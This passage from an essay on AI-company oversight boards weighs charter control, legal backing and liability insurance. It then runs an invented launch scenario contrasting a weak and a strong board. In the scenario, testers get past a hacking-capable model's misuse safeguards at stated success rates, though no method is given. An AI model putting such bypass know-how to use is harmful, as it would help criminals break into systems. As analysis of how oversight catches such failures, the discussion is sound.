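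If the company can change the charter alone, it can remove any of these powers after a disagreement with the board. The Oversight Board can block changes to its charter, but Anthropic's shareholders can apparently overrule its trustees with enough votes. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission.

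Founders have a fair reason to want the power to amend a board's charter, since a mistake in the first version could otherwise become permanent. Delaying amendments until a year after the company announces them, and exempting cases already before the board, would meet part of that concern. Founders could then correct a bad rule but could not use the change to escape an unwelcome decision.

A company can also abandon its board unless a law requires it to keep one. Leicht, in *send them in*, wants the US government to secure outside evaluators' access to AI companies, so that the evaluators can investigate incidents and examine safety practices before anything goes wrong. But government involvement could make the evaluators answer to politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled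 by the White House. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling on dismissing officials makes this risk more serious. A law could reduce it by requiring each company to have a board and protecting the board's access and charter, while leaving individual decisions to its members.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of auditors chosen by the developers. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to find out how likely one is. Insurance should work best for moderate harm. An insurer with $5 billion would go bankrupt whether an accident cost $10 billion or $500 billion, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish between the two.

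| Feature | Failure it prevents | Strongest case for it | Strongest case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic referral | Managers bypass the board | The board hears about cases managers would rather hide | It can delay harmless releases |
| Binding decisions | Managers ignore the board | Only a veto stops a determined company | Members may block a useful product |
| Protected, staggered terms | The company replaces its critics | Members can refuse a launch and keep their seats | Poor members are hard to remove |
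| Money paid in advance | The company punishes a ruling with cuts | The board can keep its own staff | A board with secure funding may stop being useful |
| Access to records and staff | Managers choose what the board knows | The board can check the company's claims | More people could leak secrets |
| Right to publish | The company overrules the board in secret | Even an advisory body gains influence | Reports may reveal dangerous details |
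| Duty to answer | The company files advice unread | Outsiders can check the company's reasons | The company can send an empty reply |
| Shared control of the charter | The company rewrites the rules after a clash | The promise becomes hard to break | Early mistakes become hard to correct |
| Backing in law | The company abolishes the board | The board no longer depends on goodwill | Politicians may gain control of it |

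### One release under two designs

In an invented example, a company plans to launch a model in three weeks, shortly before a rival does. The model is very good at finding flaws in software. Its safeguards are meant to stop criminals from using it to break into systems, but the company's own testers got past them in 12 of 200 attempts. The weak board has seven part-time advisers, while the strong one has nine members, its own staff and all the features in the table.

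| Day | Weak board | Strong board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managers choose to consult the advisers and send a short summary, which says that the safeguards blocked 94 per cent of attacks. | The model has passed a set level of hacking ability, so the company must give the board its full test records. |
| 5 | Two advisers ask for the test records. The company refuses, citing trade secrets. | An employee tells the board's staff about an easier method of attack. Using it on the company's machines, they succeed in 60 of 400 attempts, or 15 per cent. |
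| 10 | The advisers vote four to three to recommend a delay. | The board hears the managers' case and votes six to three to refuse the release until the rate falls below 1 per cent. |
| 12 | The chief executive thanks the advisers and keeps the launch date. | Four of the company's seven directors vote to override the board, one short of the five they need. |
| 21 | The company launches the model and announces that independent experts reviewed it. The advisers have signed non-disclosure agreements and cannot correct the impression. | The board publishes its reasons but leaves out the method of attack. The company replies with a date for the repair. |
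| 34 | Criminals have found the easier method. The company tells reporters about the expert review. | The staff get past the repaired safeguards in 2 of 400 attempts, or 0.5 per cent. The board approves the release. |

The strong board delays the launch by 13 days, and the company may lose customers to its rival. If the rival's safeguards are just as poor, criminals can use that model instead, which no board at a single company can prevent. Criminals might also find a method that the strong board's staff missed, and the board would then deserve part of the blame for approving the release.

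The strong board's powers depend heavily on one another. Without access to the records and staff, its members would have seen the same reassuring summary as the weak board, and might well not have used their veto. If managers had controlled the agenda, they could have called the model an update, leaving the board with nothing to use its budget and staff on. If the company could have dismissed members at will, it could have reversed the six-to-three vote by replacing two of them. If the directors could have amended the charter by a simple majority, the four who lost the override vote could have raised the hacking threshold instead.

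The right to publish and the duty to answer would have helped the weak board more than they helped the strong one, whose veto had already stopped the release. The weak board's four dissenting advisers could have told customers before the launch that they had recommended a delay and that the company had refused to show them the test records.
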